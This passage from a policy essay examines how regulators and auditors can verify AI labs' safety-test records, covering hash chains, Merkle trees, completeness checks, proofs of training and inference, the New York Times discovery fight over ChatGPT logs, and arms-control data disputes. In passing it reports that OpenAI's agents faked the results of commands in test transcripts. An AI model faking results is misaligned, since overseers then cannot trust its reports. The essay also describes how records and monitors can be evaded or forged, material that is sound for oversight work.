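Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such trust is a poor basis for safety standards. She wrote in a personal capacity, about six weeks before her employer, METR, published its heavily redacted report. She says the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for outsiders to rely on an evaluator's private judgement, and that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify. Her argument is persuasive where experts disagree about what the evidence means, as they did at Anthropic. It is less persuasive for a simple question,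 such as whether a lab ran 400 trials, because a trusted auditor could answer it without publishing the transcripts.

### What the AI Office is asking

The EU may soon develop its own view of these terms. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, which it defines as employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office wants advice on:

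- which internal-only models, training data, logs and incident records evaluators should see, and for how long
- how evaluators and providers should resolve disputes about widening an assessment
- what evaluators may publish, including the access that a provider refused
- when a provider may redact or delay a report, and how the report should describe the missing material

The AI Office has also worked on who should get this access. At a July workshop, it presented a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from providers, as the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains.

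The call cites the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedding evaluators and Apollo's principles as illustrations of what a submission could cover, and the research organisation GovAI's white paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, as an example of the approach. The Forum also publishes a more general standard, AEF-1. Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever an evaluation covers, and recommends disclosing relevant system prompts, training information, earlier test results and known vulnerabilities. "Sufficient" is about as open to dispute as "insufficient" is in Article 92. AEF-1 may be more useful for describing access than for deciding how much to grant, and Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

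The AI Office can choose between two existing approaches to redaction. Anthropic's October terms rely on a preset list of categories, while OpenAI's cover confidential information in general. A list seems easier to enforce, because an evaluator can ask which category a redaction belongs to. The AI Office could presumably also request the unredacted version of an evaluator's report under Article 91, an option private evaluators lack.

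## How can outsiders check that records are genuine and complete?

Even a regulator that receives every page unredacted has to trust that the lab's records are authentic, complete and true. A record is authentic if nobody has altered it since the system wrote it. A set of records is complete if nothing is missing. A record is true if it describes what happened.

Records can be authentic, complete or true without being all three. If someone at the lab changed a success to a failure in a transcript in June, that transcript is not authentic. If the lab ran 500 trials and lodged 400, each transcript may be authentic and true, but the set is incomplete. The transcripts in which OpenAI's agents faked the results of commands could be authentic and still be false.

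Cryptography can settle authenticity almost entirely, but it helps much less with completeness and hardly at all with truth. Abak (2026), who proposes a format for records of AI decisions in *AIREP*, points out that anyone with a valid key can correctly sign a false report.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

One hash of a finished file is enough for 400 transcripts. For a log that keeps growing, a lab can use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, computes it essentially as

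h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i),

where r_i is the text of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An outsider who holds only the latest hash can therefore detect a change to any earlier entry.

Without an outside copy, the lab could edit entry 500 and recompute the rest of the chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar point about Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks depend on trusting Amazon. Such checks work only if the company that runs the log is not a party to the dispute.

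The Commission already requires digital signatures. To sign a file, the lab uses a private key that only it holds to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The lab can't later deny signing the file, but it could sign a different version in October and date it March.

A trusted timestamp lets anyone confirm that a file existed by a given time. The lab sends the file's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the file. *Mandato* notes that EU law presumes the integrity of records sealed by a qualified provider. A timestamp doesn't show that the trials took place. It also doesn't stop a lab from timestamping several versions and later producing the most convenient one, so a format should specify which timestamp counts.

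### Proving that one entry belongs to a log

To check a single entry against one hash of a whole file, an auditor needs the whole file. A Merkle tree avoids this.

1. The lab computes a hash of each entry.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.
4. It lodges the root with an outsider.

Suppose the log has eight entries and the auditor wants to check the third. The lab supplies that entry, the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the other three hashes in order, and checks that it matches the root. Eight entries need three hashes because 2^3 = 8. A million entries need 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. With the common 32-byte hash, the proof takes

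20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

A lab could use such a proof to show a regulator one transcript from the March set without revealing the other 399. This requires very little computing power. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a system that processed more than 130,000 entries a second using less than 5 MB of memory.

The method has also long been used on the web. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). These logs also make it possible to prove that a newer version of a log only adds to an older one.

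A dishonest operator can still keep two logs and show a different one to each checker, as *NovaFabric* warns. A lab might do this to officials in Brussels and Sacramento, who would not notice unless they compared roots. *NovaFabric*'s remedy is to have several independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

### Why a sealed log can still be incomplete

A Merkle root covers only what the lab put into the tree. If the lab left out 100 trials, the proofs for the other 400 will still be valid. Zhao proves that no reliable method can use the lab's own records alone to conclude that nothing is missing, however well the lab has sealed them. Confirming completeness requires a record that the lab does not write. In Zhao's example, an agent's correctly signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four.

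Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested on working software whether a hash chain exposes false records. An AI agent runs inside a harness, a program that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

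They then kept a second ledger outside the harness to record the harness's calls to the model and its actions on the computer. In a test whose rules they had set in advance, comparing the two accounts exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. The comparison also revealed an unplanted fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, which had failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs.

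These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and most of the altered records contained a single change, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for days. A lab that controlled both the log and the ledger could also make them agree. Still, this is the best direct evidence available on how to detect omissions, and it favours having a second writer keep a separate record over putting a stronger seal on the log.

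### Four ways to find missing runs

A lab can register each run with the auditor before it starts, giving the hash of the weights, the test and the number of trials. If the results never arrive, the auditor knows to ask for them. But the lab could practice in secret and register only the tests it expects to go well. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the tasks at random after the lab has registered the model.

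Consecutive numbering exposes some gaps, such as a jump from trial 211 to trial 213, which needs an explanation. It doesn't reveal trials that the lab deleted from the end, so Abak has an outside witness sign the latest hash, the number of entries and the time. Numbering also can't reveal a trial that the lab ran outside the numbering system.

Computing bills can help reveal unlogged trials. If each of the 400 logged trials used 20 chip-hours, the bill should show about 8,000. A bill for 10,000 would cover another 100 trials, although crashes and debugging might also explain the difference. This check works best when safety tests have their own account, because on a cluster of 100,000 chips, the extra 2,000 chip-hours are only 72 seconds of work and would go unnoticed in the total. The bill is also weaker evidence when a lab owns its chips, since the lab then produces the bill itself.

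The simplest protection against later deletion is to send a third party a copy of each record as the system writes it. This would have saved the transcripts in the October dispute. But the third party holds only what the lab sends, so these copies can't replace registration or an outside ledger.

### How many records to check

An auditor who can't read a whole log can check a random sample. Suppose somebody altered 1% of the records and each check reliably exposes an alteration. The chance that 300 checks find at least one is

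1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

An auditor needs to sample nearly the same number of records from a log of 30,000 entries as from one of 30 million. The lab must submit the log's root hash before the auditor chooses the sample. Otherwise, the lab could fix the chosen records before submitting the hash.

The assumption that each check is reliable may nearly hold for comparisons with an independent copy, but it does not hold for reading a transcript for signs of tampering. The most accurate AI reader that Dai and colleagues tested recognised 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. At those rates, 300 checks would have about a 77% chance of catching at least one altered record (1 − 0.9951^300) and would wrongly flag about 15 clean ones.

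Sampling is also poor at finding rare problems. If the lab altered one record out of 30,000, perhaps the only one that showed a breach, 300 checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. A sample drawn from the lab's log also can't include records missing from that log, so to look for omissions, the auditor should sample from an outside list, such as registered runs or billed jobs, and ask the lab for the matching transcripts.

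### Was this the model the lab released?

Outsiders who have both the tested and the released weights can compare their hashes to check that the files are identical. But most customers reach a frontier model through a service and can't see which file the servers load. Labs may also compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. A sensible format would require labs to provide a hash of every version in service and a record of how they derived that version from the one they tested.

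An auditor can also repeat the tests on the public service, but the outputs will rarely match word for word. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that ordinary inference gives slightly different results depending on the software and on how the server groups requests, and that one changed word alters everything after it. The auditor therefore has to compare success rates, which are imprecise. If the model succeeded in 24 of 400 trials in March and 35 of 400 in October, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven, assuming independent trials. Repeating the tests could expose a very different model, but probably not a slightly altered one.

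### Training transcripts

If the hashes differ because the lab trained the model for two more weeks, a training transcript could show what happened during that time. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor can pick a checkpoint, repeat the training from there, and see whether the result is close to the lab's next checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this as a way for developers to prove that a model was theirs.

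Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments, drawing partly on nuclear inspections. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep transcripts that accounted for the snapshots. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, while governments tracked chip sales so that nobody could train on hidden ones. Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems.

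Forgery is the main difficulty. Hardware introduces small random differences when training is repeated, so an auditor has to accept any result within some tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes an attack that exploits this tolerance. The forger invents training data that barely changes the weights, so each stretch of training the auditor repeats stays within the tolerance even though the checkpoints are fake. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery can make it appear both that a model trained on certain examples and that it didn't.

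In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) made training records much harder to forge by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single bit of data changes both, so a forger can't design data to push the weights in a chosen direction. They also found that a model fits data best just after training on it. An auditor can test for this pattern at each checkpoint using 1% of the data and about 1.3% of the compute used for the original training.

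Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and also examined models with up to a billion. The tests caught transcripts that joined two separate training runs or contained invented checkpoints. But the researchers acknowledge that the method misses small additions of data, which could be enough to insert a backdoor. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data don't exist beforehand. This is a serious gap for frontier models, since OpenAI's agreement with METR concerns misbehaviour in that kind of training.

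*PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check steps during the training run. The auditor can verify a step about three times faster than the developer can perform it, and can detect a backdoor at the step where it enters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would take one to three years to develop a way to prove that a transcript is the only feasible explanation for the weights found on chips. It seems too early to require such proof for compliance, but keeping checkpoints, data order and random seeds is cheap, and a lab can't recreate them later.

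### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

A secure enclave lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and it can also provide evidence that the result is genuine. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which the lab loads its model and the auditor loads the test into an enclave that encrypts its memory. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement identifying the model, the code and the result. The signed statement then goes into a public registry. The researchers built a prototype that ran typical safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open model.

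This moves trust from the lab to the chip's manufacturer. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats covered by the H100 chip's secure mode. This matters because a lab that wanted to cheat would often have the machine in its own building. An auditor could reduce the risk by using hardware on neutral premises.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The lab publishes a commitment, which is similar to a hash of the weights, and attaches a proof to each answer showing that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. If the test transcripts and the public service's answers both have valid proofs for the same commitment, the lab must have tested the model it serves.

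Cryptographic proofs of inference take less computation than they used to, but still a lot. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for one proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published in November, introduced FlashProve, which Solberg says works on a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times the computing resources needed to run the model normally. By default, each proof covers only one token.

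Solberg's own system, Sable, takes 41 to 50 times the normal running time to prove a whole reply from a 32-billion-parameter model, at a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving a trial of 100 million tokens would cost about $1,560, and proving 400 trials would cost about $625,000. Larger models and longer contexts would cost more. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could gradually leak private weights. They are therefore suitable only for open models or trusted auditors.

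Sable also runs its proofs on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whose top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The proof is therefore of little use unless the lab tests and serves that version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids this by proving answers from unmodified services, but it needed about 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

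Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needed 15.7 to 130.6 seconds to prove a single 512-token challenge on models with up to 13 billion parameters, whereas a full training run covers billions or trillions of tokens.

For now, an auditor could reasonably ask for proofs for a random sample of answers, but not for every transcript. Even a perfect proof would show only that the model produced certain words. The lab could still have hidden other trials or run the test in a badly designed environment.

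### Machine-readable formats proposed in 2026

Three proposals try to put these ideas into a form that software can check.

| Proposal | What it sets out | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance bundles in OSCAL | Each requirement, its threshold and the result, with hashes of data and weights | A credit-scoring model and a model that labels CT scans |
| AIREP | Separate signed records of a decision, an instruction, an action and its effect | The author's own test suite, synthetic scenarios, and 18 cases run by an outside developer |
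| Zhao's auditable claims | Which records would settle a claim, and who must write them | One invented case, with no agent run |

OSCAL is a format from NIST that American cloud providers use to document their cybersecurity. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* adds 16 fields for AI, including the reason for each threshold. The lab could use these fields to record its promise to withhold a model if more than 10% of trials succeed, and its reason for choosing that limit, before it has the result.

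The tests used systems much simpler than frontier AI, though. The credit model used 1,000 loan applications and five checks, and the proposal leaves language models to future work. One of its four authors founded the company that maintains the software. The developer stores the bundle, so nothing stops it from deleting a bad run and keeping a good one.

The credit example also shows that a file can follow the format and still confuse its reader. The results give a ratio of 0.818 for the treatment of men and women, which passes the 0.80 threshold, but a breakdown by sex gives 0.787, which would fail. An auditor would have to ask whether the two figures measure different things, as they may.

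AIREP's main contribution is to separate events that people tend to treat as one. A monitor may decide to stop an agent, send the instruction, and never confirm that the agent stopped. Separate records of each step might have shown why so many of OpenAI's agents stopped at once on 12 July.

In the outside developer's test, the results matched the expected answer in 17 of 18 cases, and Abak attributes the one mismatch to a mistake in the expected answer. However, no outsider has yet built software that produces records in the current version, and nobody has measured how it performs at scale.

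Zhao's scheme is the least tested, but it addresses completeness most directly because it requires the parties to name a second writer before anyone examines the records. It would also be easy to test. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some entries, re-signing the shortened log, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. Regulators could run that trial with real safety tests on all three proposals before requiring any of them.

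## What does court discovery teach?

Regulators don't have to design every part of an evidence format, because American civil courts have had rules for electronic evidence since 2006. In discovery, which takes place before a US civil trial, each side may demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a demand must concern a claim or defence in the case, and the effort of meeting it must be proportionate to what is at stake. The lawyers run most of the process, and a judge steps in when they can't agree.

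### Rules that make opponents plan

Rule 26(f) requires the two sides to confer at least 21 days before the judge's scheduling conference. They must discuss how to preserve evidence, and they must submit a plan that includes the form in which each side will produce electronic files. With few exceptions, neither side may demand evidence from the other until they have conferred, so both have a reason to confer promptly.

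Rule 34(b) lets the side requesting files name the form it wants. The other side may object, but must then state which form it will use. If the requesting side names no form, the other side must provide the files either as it ordinarily keeps them or in another reasonably usable form. The official note to the rule adds that a party with searchable files should not hand over a version that is much harder to search. The Commission's rule that an unusable file counts as not received has a similar purpose, but is less specific about what makes a log usable.

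Rule 37(e) applies when electronic records that a party should have kept for a lawsuit are lost because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may do what is necessary to cure the harm, but no more. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or even decide the case against that party, only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

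Evidence Rule 502(d) covers the opposite mistake, handing over too much. A company that accidentally produces a confidential memo from its lawyers may lose its privilege, the right to keep the memo secret. A judge can order in advance that such a disclosure does not waive privilege, and the order also binds other federal and state courts. Companies can then produce large sets of files without paying a lawyer to read every page first. A lab that voluntarily shows a lawyer's memo to an auditor has no such order, so someone who later sues the lab may argue that it gave up its privilege.

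### What a typical protocol contains

Lawyers usually write the details into a protocol on electronically stored information, which the judge may sign as an order. The table applies the usual terms to the October dispute.

| Term | What it settles in a lawsuit | What it might say in the October dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians | Whose files, and which shared systems, each side must search | The cybersecurity testers, the managers who approved the release, and the server that stores transcripts |
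| File formats | Often page images for email, and original files for spreadsheets | Original log files, not printouts |
| Metadata fields | Author, recipients, dates, custodian and hash | Model version, hash of the weights, and the time of every action |
| Search method | Search terms or sorting software, and a check on what they miss | A list of all registered runs, checked against computing bills |
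| Redaction log | What each side removed, and on what grounds | Each passage of attack code, listed by trial |
| Source code | Where the other side's experts may read it | The test software, on an isolated computer at the lab |

Lawyers often check a search method by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected. METR's investigators improvised a similar test on the transcripts that OpenAI had selected for them.

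A protocol for source code typically provides a computer with no internet connection in a locked room. Named experts may search the code and take notes, but they can't copy it and may ask for only a limited number of printed pages. This would suit the lab in the October dispute, which refused to hand over its test software. It works less well if the regulator needs to run the software, since the lab then has to install tools, supply computing power and keep the machine working.

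### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that other publishers have since joined. The Times and the other publishers want to establish how much of their journalism OpenAI used in training and how often ChatGPT repeats it. OpenAI holds the training data and the logs of users' conversations.

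Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from a motion for sanctions by the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026). The motion is one side's account, and the public version is heavily redacted.

In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, so the judge ordered a "sandbox", laptops in one room in San Francisco on which the publishers' experts could search the data themselves. The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They say that in November OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different account, in which the Times asked for a change to the machine, the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and the Times needed only to rerun its searches.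 A protocol specifying where inspectors should store their work and who should back it up would probably have prevented the argument.

#### The order to keep everything

In January 2024 the Times asked OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output. A year later, after learning that OpenAI was still deleting logs, the publishers asked the court to make it keep those that contained their work. OpenAI replied that it had no way to identify those logs. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete.

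The order covered people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, including users who had deliberately deleted their chats. OpenAI called the order an unprecedented violation of privacy that would set a dangerous precedent. The objection had merit, but the order was so broad partly because OpenAI had said it could not carry out a narrower one.

OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and those from accounts that the publishers flagged. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs while the order was in force. In February 2026, Judge Wang said it was still an open issue whether OpenAI had complied.

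#### Twenty million conversations

The two sides also fought over how many conversations the publishers could read. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The publishers say they asked for a sample of 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI later declined to hand over the full sample. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the company proposed instead to search for conversations that involved the publishers.

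In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI replied that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. OpenAI (2025) then told the district judge, Sidney Stein, that disclosure on this scale could not be reconciled with the proportionality rule. Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found Judge Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. According to the publishers, he also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

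By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but with more than 19 billion redactions. The company had added extra layers to an AI tool that removes personal information, and the tool made over a thousand redactions per conversation. Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, near the end of the period for gathering facts.

OpenAI had also replaced part of the sample. The publishers put the share at 10%, about half because OpenAI had deleted the original conversations and half because of a processing error. (The motion's one exact figure for the error, 731,402 conversations, is less than 4% of the sample.)

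#### What has happened since

The publishers then discovered that OpenAI had held, since June 2023, 78 million conversations from which it had already removed personal details. In March 2026, more than two years into the lawsuit, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce these and 10 million others. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected work. The order, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes, required the two sides to agree on a protocol for protecting users' privacy. In May, OpenAI said that the 78 million conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, it had spent months opposing the production of data it had already made available.

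On 9 July the publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that ChatGPT's logs show substantial and systematic copying of their work. They also want the judge to tell the jury about these findings. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). OpenAI also accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

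The sanctions motion appears to be undecided. As of 2 November, the court had also not ruled on the main question, whether copyright law's fair-use doctrine permits OpenAI's use of the articles (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### What would an earlier agreement have changed?

According to the publishers, OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting them or compressing them for storage. Under an agreement made in 2023, it could have drawn a random sample from each table, removed personal details and stored the result. That would have intruded on far fewer people than the order of May 2025 and produced better evidence.

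A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 repeats an article. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14% either way. A sample of 120 million would narrow that margin only to about 6%. Replacing conversations can do much more damage than using a smaller sample. If the rate was ten times higher among the 10% that OpenAI replaced, the original sample would have contained

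18,000,000 ÷ 100,000 + 2,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 180 + 200 = 380

such conversations, whereas the altered one would contain about 200. There is no public evidence that the replaced conversations were so different, but nobody can check the ones that OpenAI deleted.

Two cheaper measures would also have helped. The sides could have tested the redaction tool on a thousand conversations before running it on 20 million, and OpenAI could have kept an inventory of its datasets and a description of their fields. According to the publishers, OpenAI said in March 2025 that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

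An agreement would have helped less with the publishers' most serious allegation, that OpenAI misled the court about what it could search. They say that a witness admitted in April 2026 that the company already had the tools. An inventory that listed search tools might have exposed a false statement sooner, but OpenAI would have written it. An agreement from 2023 might also have missed later features of ChatGPT. The publishers complain that the sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web to answer a question.

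Records of a lab's safety tests should be easier to agree on. No member of the public typed the prompts, so privacy is rarely a reason to delete or redact the records.

### Getting machine records admitted

Evidence obtained in discovery still has to be admissible at trial. Normally the side offering a record must show that it is what they say it is, and until 2017 this often meant bringing a technician to court. Two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence now allow a written certificate instead, if the other side has notice and a fair chance to challenge it.

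- Rule 902(13) covers records made by an electronic system. A qualified person certifies that the system produces an accurate result.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies that the copy matches the original, usually by comparing their hashes.

Rule 902(14) covers items like the bit-for-bit copy of the Autopilot computer's memory in the Tesla case. For the transcripts in the October dispute, an engineer could certify that the testing software recorded each trial accurately. The engineer would need to be careful, because OpenAI's agents faked the results of some commands. The other side can still argue that the records are incomplete or false.

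A certificate might also let an AI system's opinion into evidence without testing its reliability. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule on expert testimony does not clearly apply when a party offers such output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The draft covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments (reproduced in UIC Law Library, *Proposed New FRE 707*). Most people who commented found the term too broad.

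In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and rewrote it. The new draft covers only AI output. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional cases. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

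The new draft probably wouldn't apply to a transcript offered only to show what a model did, because that isn't an expert opinion. An AI grader's verdict that a trial failed and GPT-5.6 Sol's judgment of which agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face are much closer to expert opinions.

### Formats that regulators already publish

Enforcement staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, publish Data Delivery Standards and attach them to demands for documents, so they don't negotiate a new format with every company they investigate. The standards set out how to deliver emails, page images, recordings, and phone, bank and trading records. They list the metadata fields for each document, including the custodian, the time sent and a hash. For bank and trading records, a company must describe the fields and separately explain any special codes.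 The publishers could not get this sort of documentation from OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission also publishes production guides.

A regulator can therefore fix formats before it knows whom it will investigate. But these standards describe how to deliver records that a company already has, and don't require it to create or keep any. They also work well partly because nearly every company's emails have the same fields, while AI labs' transcripts are not yet so uniform. The Federal Trade Commission's guides may well apply to the emails that OpenAI and Anthropic send in reply to its October demands, but the guides were not written for evaluation transcripts.

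### Do early protocols save money?

The evidence from court discovery is limited. In 2009 the federal courts around Chicago began a pilot programme that pressed lawyers to discuss electronic evidence early and to name a person on each side to handle technical questions. In surveys, the judges overwhelmingly thought it helped. Most lawyers noticed little difference in their own cases, though those who noticed an effect usually described it as positive. The programme did not assign cases at random, so the surveys can't show how much money it saved.

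*Where the Money Goes* (Pace and Zakaras, 2012), a RAND study of 57 large productions of electronic evidence at eight companies, suggests that agreeing on a format alone has a limited effect on cost. Lawyers' review of the documents typically accounted for about 73% of the cost, and collecting and processing the files accounted for the other 27%. Even if an agreed format halved the cost of collection and processing, the total would fall by less than 14%. Agreeing on what to search for, and on what happens if someone discloses a privileged document, could save more because lawyers would have less reading to do.

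The Times case is a reason not to expect too much from agreements about evidence. The two sides negotiated how to inspect the training data and settled on a sample of 20 million conversations, but each agreement led to new disputes. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences before their request for sanctions. It's impossible to know how many disputes there would have been without any agreement.

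### How far the analogy holds

A planning conference under Rule 26(f) takes place well before trial, but only after someone has sued. By then the lab has already run its tests, and the most important records may be gone.

Discovery also has a judge who belongs to neither side. The publishers got a usable sample only after a judge's repeated orders. The European Commission can demand records and fine a provider that withholds them, but it is also the investigator, so a lab may doubt that it will decide fairly which redactions are excessive. A private evaluator such as METR has nobody to appeal to unless its contract names someone.

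A lawsuit starts with a written claim, so both sides know what is relevant. A regulator may start with a vague worry about a model, which makes it hard to judge which records it would be proportionate to request. This difference matters less when a lab has made a specific promise, such as running 400 trials before release, because the promise determines which records would prove it was kept.

Sanctions are the hardest part of discovery to carry over. The lab in the October dispute deleted its transcripts in June, before anyone had complained. Rule 37(e) would probably not apply, because it covers only records that a party should have kept for a current or foreseeable lawsuit. Under the rule's official note, a separate legal duty to keep records does not necessarily create a duty to keep them for a lawsuit. Even if the rule did apply, routinely clearing data after 90 days would hardly prove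 that the lab intended to deprive the regulator of evidence.

An evidence format would therefore need its own consequence for a missing record, preferably one that doesn't depend on the lab's motives. For example, it could count every missing trial as a successful attack. The lab recorded 24 successes and promised to withhold the model if more than 40 of the 400 trials succeeded. Under this rule, the lab could lose the transcripts of up to 16 failed attempts and still show that it had kept its promise, because the count would not exceed 40.

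## What do arms-control data exchanges teach?

A court can order a company to hand over its records and punish it for losing them. Governments that negotiate over weapons have no such court, so they have to agree on evidence among themselves, usually while distrusting each other. From 1973 to 1989, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated over cutting their armies in Central Europe but failed to reach a deal, partly because they couldn't agree on how many soldiers the Pact had there.

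### The talks on troop cuts in Europe

NATO wanted both alliances to reduce their ground troops in central Europe to about 700,000 each. In November 1973 it put the Warsaw Pact's total there at 925,000 and its own at 777,000 (Brady 1981, *Negotiating European Security*). The Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it reported 805,000. NATO's updated estimate of Pact troops was more than 150,000 higher.

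The difference determined how many ground troops the Pact would have to withdraw to reach the ceiling. The number was more than 260,000 on NATO's estimate, but only 105,000 on the Pact's own figures. In 1978 the Pact accepted the ceiling on condition that NATO accept the Pact's figures, which NATO considered inaccurate.

Brady suggests that the two sides used different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, whereas the Pact counted everyone doing a job that normally belongs to ground forces. Either rule was usable, and the negotiators might have chosen one fairly easily before anyone announced a total. By 1976, however, each side had a number that supported its case. The Pact's total of 805,000 was close to NATO's strength, which fitted the Pact's claim that the two armies were already in balance.

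NATO asked for figures on individual divisions to find out where the counts differed. The Warsaw Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to gather intelligence, and NATO could not promise that more detail would settle the matter. A lab that receives repeated requests for transcripts might make the same complaint.

In December 1985, the British government called prior agreement on data "the principal stumbling block" (Hansard, 1985). NATO dropped its demand for such agreement the same day. Under its new offer, the United States would withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500, and verification would establish how many remained (President Reagan's statement, Reagan Library, 1985). Jonathan Dean, a former head of the US delegation, welcomed the change in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna*. He put the gap in troop counts at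 about 180,000 by then, and argued that sampling inspections of arbitrarily chosen units could resolve it.

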